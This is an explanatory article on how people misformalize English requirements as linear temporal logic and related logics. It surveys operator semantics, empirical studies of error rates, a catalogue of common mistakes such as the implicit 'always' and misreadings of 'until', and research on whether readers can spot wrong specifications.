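# Errors in Translating Human Intent into Formal Temporal Specifications

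## What is a temporal specification, and where can translation go wrong?

A temporal specification is a formula that divides a system's possible behaviours over time into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It precisely states requirements such as "the two traffic lights are never green together" or "whenever someone presses the call button, the lift eventually arrives". The standard language for such formulas is linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs. Engineers have long used it to check hardware and software, and roboticists now use it to specify tasks for robots.

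Software can prove that a system meets an LTL formula, but not that the formula means what its author meant. People, including experts, often make mistakes when they translate English into LTL. Here, the author's intent is the set of behaviours the author would accept on reflection, whether or not anyone wrote it down. A formula that accepts a different set is a misformalization.

### Traces and operators

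LTL uses traces to describe what a system does. A trace is an infinite sequence of states, and each state lists the atomic propositions (basic true-or-false statements such as "the red light is on") that are true at that moment. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), who studied how students and researchers misunderstand LTL, used a panel of three lights, red, green and blue. One possible trace is red, green, red, green, and so on forever. A formula is true or false of a whole trace. It accepts the traces that make it true and rejects the others.

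The logic has four basic temporal operators in addition to "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (⇒). We number the states of a trace 0, 1, 2 and so on, and "the trace from k" means what remains after dropping the first k states.

| Formula | Usual reading | True of a trace exactly when |
|---|---|---|
| G x | always x | x is true of the trace from k, for every k |
| F x | eventually x | x is true of the trace from k, for at least one k (0 included) |
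| X x | next x | x is true of the trace from 1 |
| x U y | x until y | y is true of the trace from some k, and x is true of the trace from j for every j below k |

A formula without temporal operators constrains only the first state. For example, r ("red is on") is true of a trace in which red is on in the first state and off forever after. Operators can also nest, and their order matters. G F r is true when red is on infinitely often, while F G r is true when red eventually stays on forever.

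"Until" differs more from its English namesake than any other operator does. The formula x U y requires y to happen, so a trace on which x holds for ever and y never does fails it. Logicians have a separate operator, weak until, that accepts such a trace. The condition x also doesn't have to stop when y becomes true, so "red until green" is true of a trace on which red never goes off, provided green comes on at some point. And if y is true at the very start, there are no earlier states to check, so x need never be true. This last case is easy to overlook. Greenman and colleagues list (G r) U (¬r) as a formula that no trace can satisfy, but by the definition in their own appendix it is true of every trace that starts with red off.

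Some relatives of LTL come up often in work on specification errors. LTLf uses the same notation but interprets it over finite traces, so X x is false in the last state, which has no next state. *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (2025) describes this difference as subtle but consequential. It changes what an author can express. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a follow-up study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, makes clear that "green is on in the final state" is F G green in LTLf but has no translation into LTL. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time limits and replaces atomic propositions with numerical conditions, such as a speed above 50. It has no X because "next" has no precise meaning in continuous time, as *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) explains.

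Past-time operators look backwards from the current state. They include "yesterday", "since", and "once" (O), which is true if something holds now or held before. They add no expressive power to LTL, according to *Expressiveness of Extended Bounded Response LTL* (2021), but they can make a formula much easier to read. *Modeling Time in Computing* (2008) gives the example "every alarm is due to a fault". This is G(alarm ⇒ O fault) with a past operator, but an author without one has to write something like ¬((¬fault) U (alarm ∧ ¬fault)).

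### What engineers do with a formula

The oldest use of a temporal specification is to check an existing system or design. A program called a model checker takes a model of the system and a formula, and tries to prove that every trace the model can produce satisfies the formula. If some trace does not, the model checker returns it as a counterexample.

In synthesis, a program builds the system from the formula. *TempoBench* (2025) presents the problem as an infinite game in which, at each step, the environment chooses the inputs and the system chooses the outputs. The system wins if the resulting trace satisfies the formula. A specification is realizable if the system has a strategy that wins whatever the environment does. The synthesis program then turns that strategy into a working machine.

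Monitoring checks a system while it runs. Engineers find it useful when a full model is impractical, for instance for a neural network or a complicated physical device, and ready-made tools exist, such as the STL monitor that *RTAMT* (2025) describes. However, a monitor has access only to the beginning of a trace. One common scheme, which *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) analyses, therefore has three verdicts: true, false and unknown. Under this scheme, G ¬r becomes false as soon as a red state occurs, but it can never become true because a later state might be red.

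In each case the tool checks or builds the behaviour the formula describes, whether or not the formula's author wanted it. Greenman and colleagues write that "there are no safeguards" if the author has misunderstood the formula.

### Red is on exactly once

Suppose an author wants the red light to be on in exactly one state of the trace, at whatever point that may be. Many people write

F(r ∧ X G ¬r)

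which reads naturally enough: eventually red is on, and from the next state on it is always off. Fourteen people gave this answer in the follow-up study by Greenman and colleagues, among them researchers at a symposium on temporal logic.

The formula also accepts the trace red, red, then off for ever, although red is on twice. F needs only one state from which the part in brackets is true. State 0 fails because red is still on in the next state, but state 1 works because red is on there and never again. The formula would even accept a thousand red states, provided that they eventually stopped, because it doesn't restrict what happens before the last one. It would be correct if F referred to the first red state, and the 2022 study found signs that some experts read F that way.

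The repair is to constrain the earlier states as well:

(¬r) U (r ∧ X G ¬r)

This is true exactly when red is on in some state k and off in every state before and after k. If red is on in states 0 and 1 and off from then on, only state 1 can be k. The until operator then requires red to be off in state 0, but it is on there, so the formula is false on this trace.

The same requirement has other correct translations. One is F r ∧ G(r ⇒ X G ¬r), whose first half guarantees at least one red state and whose second half guarantees at most one. Two formulas are equivalent if they accept exactly the same traces, as this one and the earlier correct answer do, however differently they are written. If two formulas are not equivalent, one accepts at least one trace that the other rejects, called a distinguishing trace. For example, the trace "red, red, then off for ever" distinguishes the popular answer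 from the correct one. Software can compute such traces automatically.

The popular answer is too weak because it accepts every intended trace but also some unintended ones. A formula is too strong if it accepts only intended traces but misses some of them. For example, dropping the F from the popular answer gives r ∧ X G ¬r, which requires the single red state to come first and so rejects the intended trace of off, red, then off forever. A formula can also reject some intended traces while accepting some unintended ones. Dropping the G as well gives r ∧ X ¬r, which still rejects that intended trace but accepts a light that blinks on and off forever.

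How weak a formula is can be hard to see even for people who know that it is wrong. Another incorrect answer from the 2022 study was

((¬r) U r) ∧ F(r ⇒ X G ¬r)

Greenman and colleagues explain that different red states can satisfy the formula's two halves, with anything in between. The formula is even weaker than this, because an "if … then" is true wherever its "if" part is false, so any state with red off satisfies r ⇒ X G ¬r. The formula therefore accepts every trace on which red is on at least once and off at least once, including one where the light blinks forever. Moving the "off from then on" part inside the until corrects the formula.

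The two formulas also give different results in model checking and monitoring. A model checker using the popular formula would pass a panel that flashes red twice and then goes dark. A monitor using the correct formula reports a violation at the second red state, but one using the popular formula can never report anything, because the outcome always depends on what happens next. One more red state followed by darkness would make the formula true, and red for ever would make it false.

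### Where the error enters

An author starts with an intent, expresses it in an English sentence, chooses atomic propositions to represent the sentence's phrases, and combines them into a formula using temporal operators. A tool then connects the formula to a system, and a proof covers only this last step. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, makes the same distinction between specification and verification, and adds that only the user can judge whether a specification is correct.

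Sometimes the person writing a specification has not settled what they intend. The formula G(request ⇒ F response) is the textbook way to write that every request gets a response. *A Variety of Request-Response Specifications* (Aiba, Waga and colleagues, 2025) points out that it accepts the sequence request, request, response. This is fine for a customer who waves twice at a waiter, since one visit answers both waves, but not for a vending machine that has taken two coins and delivered one drink. The paper distinguishes six kinds of request-response requirement and leads the user to one of them with yes-or-no questions about whether requests may pile up, whether one response clears all of them, and whether a response may come unrequested. Someone who has never considered what should happen after a second request has no definite requirement to translate yet. Two of the six kinds also involve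 counting the open requests, which LTL cannot do, so no LTL formula expresses them correctly.

In other cases the author knows exactly what they want, but the English does not convey it. *LTLGuard* (Andresel, Mateis et al., 2026) finds at least three readings of the sentence "every request is followed by a grant": the grant comes in the same step, written in LTL as G(request ⇒ grant); in the next step, G(request ⇒ X grant); or at some later step, G(request ⇒ X F grant). No two of these formulas are equivalent.

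Professional readers disagree about what sentences like this mean. In *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?*, Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues (2021) showed 104 people who work with software requirements twelve conditional sentences, most of them taken from real documents or modelled on them. Asked what happens if the condition does not occur, respondents judged that the sentence left this open in 51% of answers and that it ruled out the consequence in 46.9%. On timing, they placed the consequence at the same time as the condition in 29.8% of answers, immediately after it in 20.1% and at some indefinite later point in 37.1%, and considered timing irrelevant in the rest. They broadly agreed that "while" means the two events are simultaneous, but did not agree on any reading of "if" or "when". Familiarity with the system did not help, since people disagreed about an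 automatic car door, which everyone understands, much as they did about spacecraft. Nearly all the respondents were non-native speakers working in Germany, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other groups.

Ambiguity can also lie in how the parts of a sentence group together. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) includes the robot instruction "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". If F≤10 means "at some moment in the first ten seconds" and G≤10 "throughout the first ten seconds", the instruction could be either of these:

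- F≤10 B ∨ (G≤10 ¬A ∧ F≤10 C), where avoiding A matters only on the way to C
- G≤10 ¬A ∧ F≤10 (B ∨ C), where it matters on either route

A robot that cuts through A and reaches B after six seconds satisfies the first formula and violates the second. Ambiguous requirements are not rare even in research papers, which give the formula alongside the English. *DeepSTL* (2021) examined 130 requirements from the literature on STL and classed 46 as clear, 43 as indirect and 41 as ambiguous.

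Translating even a clear sentence requires connecting it to the right facts about the system, a step known as grounding. Suppose the software behind the panel has one variable for "controller has switched red on" and another for "current is flowing through the red lamp". Either could reasonably represent "red is on", but they differ when the bulb burns out. The formula (¬r) U (r ∧ X G ¬r) has the correct temporal structure, but it can still be wrong if r stands for the wrong variable. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), 29 of a language-model translator's errors were wrongly formulated propositions and 18 were missing temporal operators.

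The remaining source of error is the temporal structure, where the operators combine the right propositions in the wrong way, as in F(r ∧ X G ¬r). Skill at identifying propositions does not guarantee skill at combining them. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, now an old model, identified 98.5% of the atomic propositions in 112 aerospace requirements but produced only 49 correct formulas.

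Published research also contains structural errors. Fischbach and colleagues give the formula G(¬error ⇒ ¬F message) for readers who think an error message should appear only if the system has detected an error. This formula is far too strong. Suppose the first error occurs at step 5 and the message appears at step 6. Because there is no error at step 0, the formula forbids a message from then on, so it rejects this ordinary run. G(message ⇒ O error), which uses the past operator O, comes much closer, although it would allow messages at any time after a single error. The mistake does not affect the survey, because respondents saw plain English rather than formulas.

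A wrong formula is often not enough to show which step failed. Someone who writes G(coin ⇒ F drink) for a vending machine may never have considered two coins, may have been translating a colleague's vague sentence, or may have believed that the formula requires a separate drink for each coin. Greenman and colleagues ran into this problem in their own questions. They had written "Blue will turn on" to mean that blue is on now or later, F b. Some students wrote (¬b) ∧ F b, taking "turn on" to mean a change from off to on. The researchers labeled such answers "reasonable variant" because the students had understood the logic but read the English differently.

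## How often do people write the wrong formula, and which mistakes do they make?

In a 2022 study, students on a logic course got 47% of their formulas wrong when they translated short, simple English sentences about three coloured lights into LTL. Researchers who already knew some LTL got 28% wrong. Later groups had higher or lower error rates, depending largely on their training. The kinds of mistakes vary less, and the most common ones tend to make a formula too weak.

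### How often people get it wrong

Greenman and colleagues began the 2022 study, *Little Tricky Logic*, after two of them heard a roboticist introduce LTL with a mistake that neither the speaker nor a fairly knowledgeable audience noticed. The study ran in four rounds over two years. In round 1, 90 students on an applied logic course at a US university wrote LTL questions for one another and answered them. Students wrote the questions because experts tend to overlook what beginners find hard. From nearly 1,800 answers, the researchers identified fifteen suspected misconceptions, which they then tested on new people. Round 2 had 57 students from the next year's course, round 3 had 29 researchers (22 of them working at least partly in formal methods), and round 4 had 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud over Zoom.

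In the later rounds, participants translated English sentences into LTL, explained LTL formulas in English, and judged whether a given trace satisfied a given formula. The last task tests whether people know what the operators mean, without requiring translation.

For the 2024 follow-up, Greenman and colleagues used similar questions but added LTLf, the version of LTL for finite traces. They surveyed two classes at a UK university who had heard lectures on both logics, and attendees of a research symposium on LTLf. They also surveyed US students on an embedded systems course who were new to temporal logic. These students answered one survey after reading a textbook and a second, harder one after their first lecture on LTL.

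| Group | People | Wrong, LTL to English | Wrong, English to LTL or LTLf |
|---|---|---|---|
| US logic students, 2021 | 57 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 29 | 15% | 28% |
| US logic students thinking aloud, 2022 | 11 | 24% | 47% |
| UK students, 2023 | 22 | 16% | 21% |
| UK students, 2024 | 18 | 16% | 25% |
| Symposium attendees, 2023 | 24 | 20% | 34% |
| US beginners, before any lecture | 31 | 48% | 66% |
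| US beginners, after one lecture | 24 | 39% | 63% |

The first three rows come from the 2022 study and the others from the follow-up. The percentages count answers rather than people.

Every group made more mistakes writing formulas than explaining them. This may be partly because an English explanation can be acceptable without showing whether the person knows what an operator means, such as "red is on until green is on" for r U g. The two tasks also used different questions, and Greenman and colleagues leave open whether reading LTL is generally easier than writing it. Judging traces was easier still in the follow-up, where the UK students got only 2% to 3% wrong.

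The figures for researchers are less reliable than those for students. Each researcher in the 2022 study wrote only two formulas, so the 28% represents about 16 wrong answers out of 58. The margin of error is roughly 12 percentage points either way, even if those answers are treated as independent. The symposium attendees had fifteen minutes for a survey that did not explain LTLf, and fewer than half of them said they knew it. The survey also asked for each formula in both logics, so one misunderstanding could count twice. Their 34% error rate suggests that specialists working quickly get simple formulas wrong fairly often, but it doesn't mean that they know less than students who got 21% wrong on a homework exercise shortly after a lecture.

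The UK class of 2023, however, got 92% right on the question set from the 2022 study, which they answered as homework after a lecture on LTL and before starting on LTLf. On much the same questions, the US logic students got about three quarters right, and the US beginners got 64% right after their lecture. The 92% covers all three tasks, and nine of the nineteen questions needed only a yes or no about a trace. But even if all the UK class's mistakes had been in the five writing questions, they would have got about 30% of those wrong, well below the earlier students' 47%.

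The follow-up does not explain why this class did so well. Its members were final-year and master's students who had chosen a course built around LTLf, so they may have been unusually able or motivated. The US students received credit for taking part whether or not their answers were correct. Greenman and colleagues left the class's LTL answers out of their analysis because they were so good, so the 21% in the table comes from a different, harder survey. The class's results are an exception to the claim that "people get half of LTL formulas wrong".

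### From wrong answers to types of mistake

Software can determine whether a formula is wrong by checking whether it is equivalent to a correct one. But two people may write equivalent wrong formulas for different reasons, so a person has to read the answers and judge what each author misunderstood.

For the 2022 study, two of the authors sorted wrong formulas into types independently, then met to discuss their disagreements and rewrite the definitions. They did this eight times and made 18 significant revisions. Finally, each of them labelled the same 28 formulas alone, and they measured their agreement with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

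κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For example, if two people agree on 90% of items but would have agreed on 20% by chance, kappa is (0.9 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or about 0.88. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Greenman and colleagues reached 0.91. One rater then labelled the remaining formulas, and the other spot-checked the results.

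Without an agreement score like this, the counts below might only reflect one person's habits. But high agreement does not prove that the labels are right. The two coders had spent eight rounds learning to label answers alike, and the paper notes that they may have aligned their biases rather than removed them. In the follow-up, kappa was 0.79 for the LTLf survey and 0.83 for the beginners' first survey, though the second figure is based on only thirteen answers.

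The coders could not classify 24 of the 115 wrong formulas that the UK students and symposium attendees wrote, because these 24 either had too many mistakes or fitted no category.

### A catalogue of mistakes

The table gives an example of each main type, using the names from the two studies. As before, r, g and b mean that the red, green or blue light is on. The last column gives a distinguishing trace and shows whether the wrong formula accepts or rejects it; the correct formula does the opposite.

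| Mistake | What the author means | Correct formula | Wrong formula | Distinguishing trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit G | Whenever red is on, blue is on then or later | G(r ⇒ F b) | r ⇒ F b | Nothing on, then only red forever: accepts |
| Implicit F | Blue is on at some point | F b | b | Nothing on, then blue forever: rejects |
| Implicit Prefix | Green is on for zero or more states, then off for good | g U G ¬g | G F ¬g | Green blinks forever: accepts |
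| Weak U | Blue does not come on before red does | (G ¬b) ∨ ((¬b) U r) | (¬b) U r | Nothing ever on: rejects |
| Exclusive U | Red stays on until green takes over from it | r U (g ∧ ¬r) | r U g | Red on forever, green on from state 1: accepts |
| Bad State Index | Red stays on until green comes on, and blue comes on then or later | r U (g ∧ F b) | (r U g) ∧ F b | Red and blue, then green, then nothing: accepts |
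| Cycle G | Blue alternates on and off, starting with on | b ∧ G(b ⇒ X(¬b ∧ X b)) | G(b ∧ X ¬b) | On, off, on, off, and so on: rejects |
| Trace-Split U | Green is on for zero or more states, then off for good | g U G ¬g | (G g) U (G ¬g) | Green once, then off forever: rejects |
| Spreading X | Red is never on for three states in a row | G ¬(r ∧ X r ∧ X X r) | G ¬X X X r | Red three times, then off forever: accepts |

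In the 2022 study, the most common mistake in written formulas was Implicit G, with 64 cases among roughly 175 wrong answers. The catch-all category Other Implicit, for formulas that left out some other constraint, had 42 cases. Bad State Quantification, which covers wrong or superfluous uses of G, F and U, had 25. Some formulas contained more than one mistake.

A larger and more recent set of answers gives the same ranking. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 254 users of a teaching program answered 2,261 multiple-choice questions and got 23% wrong. Implicit G accounted for 29% of the mistakes, Other Implicit for 24% and Bad State Quantification for 19%. The program's design weakens this confirmation, because users can pick only wrong options built from the existing catalogue and get more practice on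 their weak points.

#### Leaving out "always" and "eventually"

The Implicit G formula r ⇒ F b applies only at the first state. If red is off at the start, the formula is true whatever happens later, so a system can turn red on repeatedly without ever turning blue on. People can also omit a G deeper inside a formula. Someone who wants blue to stay on forever once red has come on may write G(r ⇒ b) instead of G(r ⇒ G b). Every writing question in the 2022 study received at least one answer that was missing a G.

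People made the same mistake when explaining formulas in English. Given r ⇒ X X X r, which requires only that red is on in state 3 if it is on in state 0, 16 people explained it as a rule for the whole trace. This makes it unlikely that people just forget to type the G when writing formulas. They seem to assume that a rule applies at all times unless otherwise stated, as most rules in English do. For example, "If the alarm sounds, leave the building" applies whenever the alarm sounds.

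Implicit F has a similar cause, but here people supply a missing "eventually". One trace in the 2022 study began with green and blue on and continued with all three lights on. The formula r is false here because red is off in the first state. Students who make this mistake treat r as if it meant that red comes on at some point. In that study, 14 answers about traces showed Implicit F. So when people see a bare r, some supply "always" and others "eventually", depending on the question.

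#### Saying too little about what comes before

Many of the Other Implicit answers in 2022 were versions of F(r ∧ X G ¬r), the common wrong answer for "red is on exactly once". This formula doesn't restrict what happens before the last red state. In the follow-up, Greenman and colleagues gave this mistake its own name, Implicit Prefix.

This is the clearest example of a mistake that experts still make. Four people at the symposium made it in both LTL and LTLf, producing eight wrong formulas. Each attendee saw only two of the five writing questions, chosen at random, so probably only about ten of them saw this one. If so, around 40% of the specialists who saw the question made the mistake. The sample is tiny, but formal methods researchers also made the mistake in 2022, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

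The formula G F ¬g in the table is a more extreme case. Four beginners wrote it for a green light that may stay on for a while but must then go off for good. The formula requires only that the light is off infinitely often, so the light never has to go off for good. The follow-up describes the formula as allowing green to flicker before it finally goes off, which wrongly implies that the light must eventually stay off.

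Other answers in this group rest on the assumption that things stay as they are unless someone mentions a change. For the same sentence with a red light, the correct formula is r U G ¬r, but the 2022 catalogue includes the answer

r ∧ F G ¬r

or "red is on now, and eventually it is off for good". Someone who writes this probably pictures red staying on in between. LTL makes no such assumption, so the formula accepts red, off, red, then off forever. It also requires red to be on at the start, although the sentence allows it to be on for zero states.

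A temporal formula does not imply that things stay the same unless it specifies a change. Students mistakenly assumed that it does. The assumption is reasonable in a story, where a lamp stays lit until somebody puts it out, or in a program, where a variable in most languages keeps its value until an instruction changes it. They made this mistake both about lights and about the locomotive that replaced them in round 4, which suggests that it doesn't depend on the example.

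The 2022 catalogue wrongly lists F x as a mistake for (¬x) U x, and Prasad and colleagues repeat the example in 2025. The two formulas are equivalent, because if x is ever true, there is a first state in which it is true, and x is false in every state before that.

#### English "until" and logical until

Weak U and Exclusive U are misconceptions about what U means. People with Weak U think x U y is true if x holds forever, even if y never holds. People with Exclusive U think x has to stop when y begins.

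Weak U and Exclusive U are both common when people read formulas. Half the students in round 2 of the 2022 study showed Weak U, as did nine of the eleven in round 4. One question asked for an explanation of (r U b) ∧ G r, which means that red is always on and blue comes on at some point. Under the Weak U reading, U does not require blue to come on, so the first half adds nothing to the second and the formula means only that red is always on. According to the paper, the most common error in explaining formulas was placing a correct constraint at the wrong time, but its table has 34 cases of Weak U, 24 of that error and 21 of Exclusive U.

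English probably encourages both mistakes. In slides for a 2026 talk, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, contrast two rules along these lines:

- A robot must not leave its dock until it has fully charged.
- The motor keeps running until the robot arrives.

A robot that stays in the dock for a while after charging has not broken the first rule, but the second sentence suggests that the motor goes off on arrival. LTL's U always works like the first rule in this respect, so an author who means the second needs to add that the motor goes off. The first rule also shows where Weak U may come from. If the charger is broken and the robot waits in the dock forever, most people would say it has obeyed the rule, although the corresponding U formula is false.

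In written formulas, by contrast, the 2022 study found only two cases of Weak U and none of Exclusive U. Greenman and colleagues still had little confidence in participants' use of U, because people misapplied it in many other ways. The writing questions also provided few opportunities to detect these two misconceptions. A question can reveal Weak U, for instance, only if the sentence to be translated calls for the weak version of the operator.

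In *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic*, Czepa, Amiri and colleagues (2019) tested how well 215 students could write business rules in LTL and two other notations. As an example of a correct answer, they translate "activity 2 must not happen unless activity 1 has already happened" as (¬activity2) U activity1. This formula is too strong, because it also requires activity 1 to happen. A company that never performs either activity obeys the rule but violates the formula. Weak until, which the paper defines a few paragraphs earlier, would have avoided the problem.

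Trace-Split U is a rarer mistake, with only five cases in the follow-up. The formula (G g) U (G ¬g) reads as "always green until always not green", which sounds like a fair description of a light that stays on for a while and then goes off for good. Whoever writes this seems to think that the first G covers only the part of the trace before the change. In LTL it covers everything from the current state onwards, so green could never go off. The formula is therefore true only when green is never on. Two answers from the symposium were too permissive rather than too strict. They gave (F b) U (F b) for "blue is on in at least two states", which is true as soon as blue is on once. A correct formula is F(b ∧ X F b).

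#### The right condition at the wrong time

Bad State Index errors apply a correct condition at the wrong moment. In the table's example, blue should come on no earlier than green. Moving F b outside the until means it is evaluated from the start of the trace, so it is satisfied even if blue comes on only before green.

A simpler version of this mistake comes from the word "and". In English, "she opened the door and walked in" describes two events in order, but in LTL r ∧ g puts both in the same state. Four answers in the 2022 study used a plain "and" where the sentence needed r ∧ X g, and thirteen made a similar mistake with "if … then". If someone wants green to follow red by one step but writes G(r ⇒ g), the formula rejects the intended sequence of red, green, then nothing, and wrongly accepts red and green together followed by nothing.

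Software can make the confusion worse. The students used a tool called Electrum, which writes the X operator as "after". Some of them naturally used it to join two events, as in "red after not red". Electrum inserts an "and" wherever two terms have only a space between them, so it accepted the following formula for the rule that red, whenever it is on, must go off for one state and then come back on:

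always (Red after (not Red) and (not Red) after Red)

Electrum interprets this as G(r ∧ X ¬r ∧ ¬r ∧ X r). No trace satisfies it, since red would have to be on and off at the same time. The researchers later renamed the operator "next_state".

Cycle G and Spreading X are also mistakes about timing. Someone who writes G(b ∧ X ¬b) seems to want G to apply to states 0 and 1, then to states 2 and 3, and so on. But G applies to every state, so the formula requires blue to be both off and on in state 1. Only two people made this mistake, twice each, so it may not be widespread.

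With Spreading X, people think X X X r covers several states, when it refers only to the state three steps ahead. G ¬X X X r is therefore a wrong translation of "red cannot stay on for three states in a row". The formula allows red in states 0, 1 and 2, even in all three, but forbids it from state 3 onwards, even for a single state.

Eleven of the beginners' answers to this question spread X in this way. The mistake also appeared in round 1 of the 2022 study, when students had heard only two lectures and had done no LTL homework because of the pandemic. The researchers dropped it from their list because they found very little sign of it in later rounds. When they asked directly whether X constrains two states, 95% of round 2 students and all round 4 students answered correctly. A little practice seems to remove this misconception, unlike the belief about F that leads to Implicit Prefix.

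#### Traces that end

In LTLf, the ordinary next operator (X) is always false in the last state. Weak next (Xw) requires the condition to hold in the next state only if there is one. Greenman and colleagues found 32 answers with what they call Length errors, which get the permitted number of states wrong.

One question described a blue light that starts on, is off in the second state and keeps alternating from there. Nine answers from the UK students were of this form:

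b ∧ G(b ⇒ Xw(¬b ∧ Xw b))

This accepts a trace that consists of a single blue state, because weak next is true when there is nothing left. The sentence mentions a second state, so there should be at least two. Adding X ¬b at the front fixes this:

b ∧ X ¬b ∧ G(b ⇒ Xw(¬b ∧ Xw b))

Replacing every Xw with X would give a correct formula in ordinary LTL but not in LTLf. Every blue state would then need another blue state two steps later, which is impossible in a finite trace.

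Seven people missed a similar consequence when they read G(r ⇒ X(¬r ∧ X r)) as an LTLf formula. The formula accepts traces of any length, but only those in which red is never on. One of the seven explained that red goes off and then comes on again, and that the trace needs at least three states.

Some laws of LTL also fail in LTLf, where traces are finite. "Not next x" and "next not x" mean the same thing in LTL, but in the last state of a finite trace the first is true and the second is false. The symposium attendees got 21% of the answers wrong when asked which of several such laws still hold in LTLf, compared with 7% for each UK class.

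Experience with one logic can mislead people about what another can express. Six answers gave F G g as an LTL formula for "green is on in the final state", although an infinite trace has no final state. In 2022, people made the opposite mistake in seven answers across the first two rounds, wrongly claiming that LTL could not express a sentence.

### Slips and misconceptions

A wrong answer may be only a slip, made because the person was tired, misread the question or put a bracket in the wrong place. A misconception is a stable wrong belief about what the logic means, and it will keep causing errors until it is corrected. Rereading a formula can catch a slip, but someone with a misconception will misunderstand the formula again and approve it.

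A single answer cannot show which of the two has occurred. Greenman and colleagues designed round 4 of the 2022 study mainly to find out, by having students explain their reasoning as they worked. Nine of eleven students made the Weak U error while talking through their answers, so it is hard to attribute to carelessness. But some of these students may have been guessing. When a student was unsure what an operator meant, the interviewer asked for possible meanings and told the student to pick one and continue. An error made that way reflects a gap in knowledge more than a firm false belief.

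The consistency of some mistakes also suggests that they come from misconceptions. In the follow-up, the UK students and symposium attendees who made the Implicit Prefix mistake made it in both logics. However, a single slip could also have produced both errors, because the survey asked for the two formulas together and let people write "same" for the second. The Implicit G mistakes are better evidence because people make them in different tasks, both omitting G when they write formulas and imagining it when they read them.

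Some misconceptions also lead to correct formulas, so counting wrong answers can miss them. Someone who thinks that r U g doesn't guarantee that g eventually holds may write (r U g) ∧ F g. This formula is correct because the added F g is redundant, but the same person will misread r U g when it appears alone. Greenman and colleagues found some signs of this in spot checks of correct answers, but did not count them.

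### When the question is at fault

Some answers counted as wrong were reasonable translations of an unclear sentence. The 2022 study labelled 18 formulas from round 2 as reasonable variants, including the "turn on" answers mentioned earlier. Without them, that round's error rate would be about 41% instead of 47%.

The researchers then reworded some questions and found one such answer in round 3 and none in round 4. Better wording probably explains at least some of the drop, though the later rounds were also much smaller. The round 4 students still got 47% of their formulas wrong, so clearer English evidently did not remove the difficulty.

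Real requirements are rarely tested this way. In a survey of practitioners by Fischbach and colleagues, only 56 of 104 people chose the same combination of logical reading and timing even for the sentence with the most agreement. Two engineers who each correctly formalize their own reading of such a sentence therefore have a fair chance of writing formulas with different meanings. The light-panel studies deliberately avoid this problem to test knowledge of the logic, so their error rates leave out much of what goes wrong when people turn an intent into a formula.

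### From light panels to real systems

Both studies asked about abstract formulas with three propositions, and participants weren't specifying systems they were building. Real specifications have longer formulas and many more variables, and Greenman and colleagues suspect that they contain other kinds of mistakes too. But engineers usually have colleagues who can review their work, and more than a few minutes to do it. Since errors could be more or less common in industrial projects than in the studies, it would be unwise to apply the studies' percentages to them.

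Participants were also supposed to work without tools that test what a formula means. The round 2 students could check their syntax, but the instructions did not allow them to check whether the formula was correct. Such tools would have quickly caught some of the mistakes above. For example, a program can report at once that no trace satisfies G(b ∧ X ¬b), and checking a working panel against it immediately produces a counterexample.

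Other mistakes could pass unnoticed. If an author checks F(r ∧ X G ¬r) against a panel that turns its red light on exactly once, the checker will approve the panel, and the author will get no warning that the formula also allows some faulty panels. Greenman and colleagues make the same point about their study's lack of tools, noting that a checker gives no counterexample when a system and its specification are wrong in the same way.

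## Can people recognise a wrong specification by reading it?

People often fail to notice that a specification is wrong, even when checking it is their only task. In the most direct test, 62 people judged whether sets of temporal rules would always win a simple game, and they got 45% of the cases right. Half of the specifications were valid, so approving all of them would have scored about 50%. Most participants had no training in logic, and the task required more than reading, so we can't infer from this result how well engineers review each other's formulas. But trained readers have shown some of the same weaknesses in other studies.

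### An untested claim

Researchers often recommend temporal logic for robots on the grounds that people can read it. Each part of a formula refers to something recognisable, such as a speed or a position, unlike the individual numbers inside a neural network, which have no obvious meaning. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 on temporal logic and interpretability, and found 25 that claimed people could interpret formal specifications. Three of the 25 cited social-science research to support this claim. None included a test in which anyone besides its own authors was asked to interpret the specifications.

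One published formula includes the condition that z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. Every symbol has a meaning, but it's hard to tell from the formula what the system will do.

### Will these rules always win?

Siu and colleagues then ran their own experiment. They recruited volunteers from the general public and emailed formal methods research groups to add some experts. Each participant saw 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. Each case had a map for a game of capture the flag and a specification in STL, a relative of LTL with time limits and numerical conditions. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who stood still. Participants chose between three answers: every plan that satisfies the specification wins, no plan can satisfy it, or some plan satisfies it and loses.

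A simplified example shows what this involves. Suppose there are no red players, blue starts at home, and the rules are

F≤20 flag ∧ F≤20 home

where "flag" and "home" mean that blue is at that place. It is natural to imagine blue fetching the flag and bringing it back within 20 steps. But blue is at home in state 0, which already satisfies the second half, so it could walk to the flag and stay there. The rules therefore permit a plan that doesn't win. F≤10(flag ∧ F≤10 home) repairs them, because blue then has to be at home after reaching the flag.

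Participants saw each specification as a raw formula, as English text, or as a decision tree. The English text had each condition on its own line, with indentation to show which conditions belonged together. Readers of a decision tree check one condition at a time and follow the matching branch. Everyone first worked through an introduction to the game and the notation, with practice questions and feedback. The researchers paid for each correct answer and offered a bonus for the best score.

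The mean score was 13.6 out of 30, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would average 33%. Beating that doesn't show much understanding, because someone who ignored the specifications could also average 45% by answering "valid" 80% of the time and splitting the rest evenly between the other two answers.

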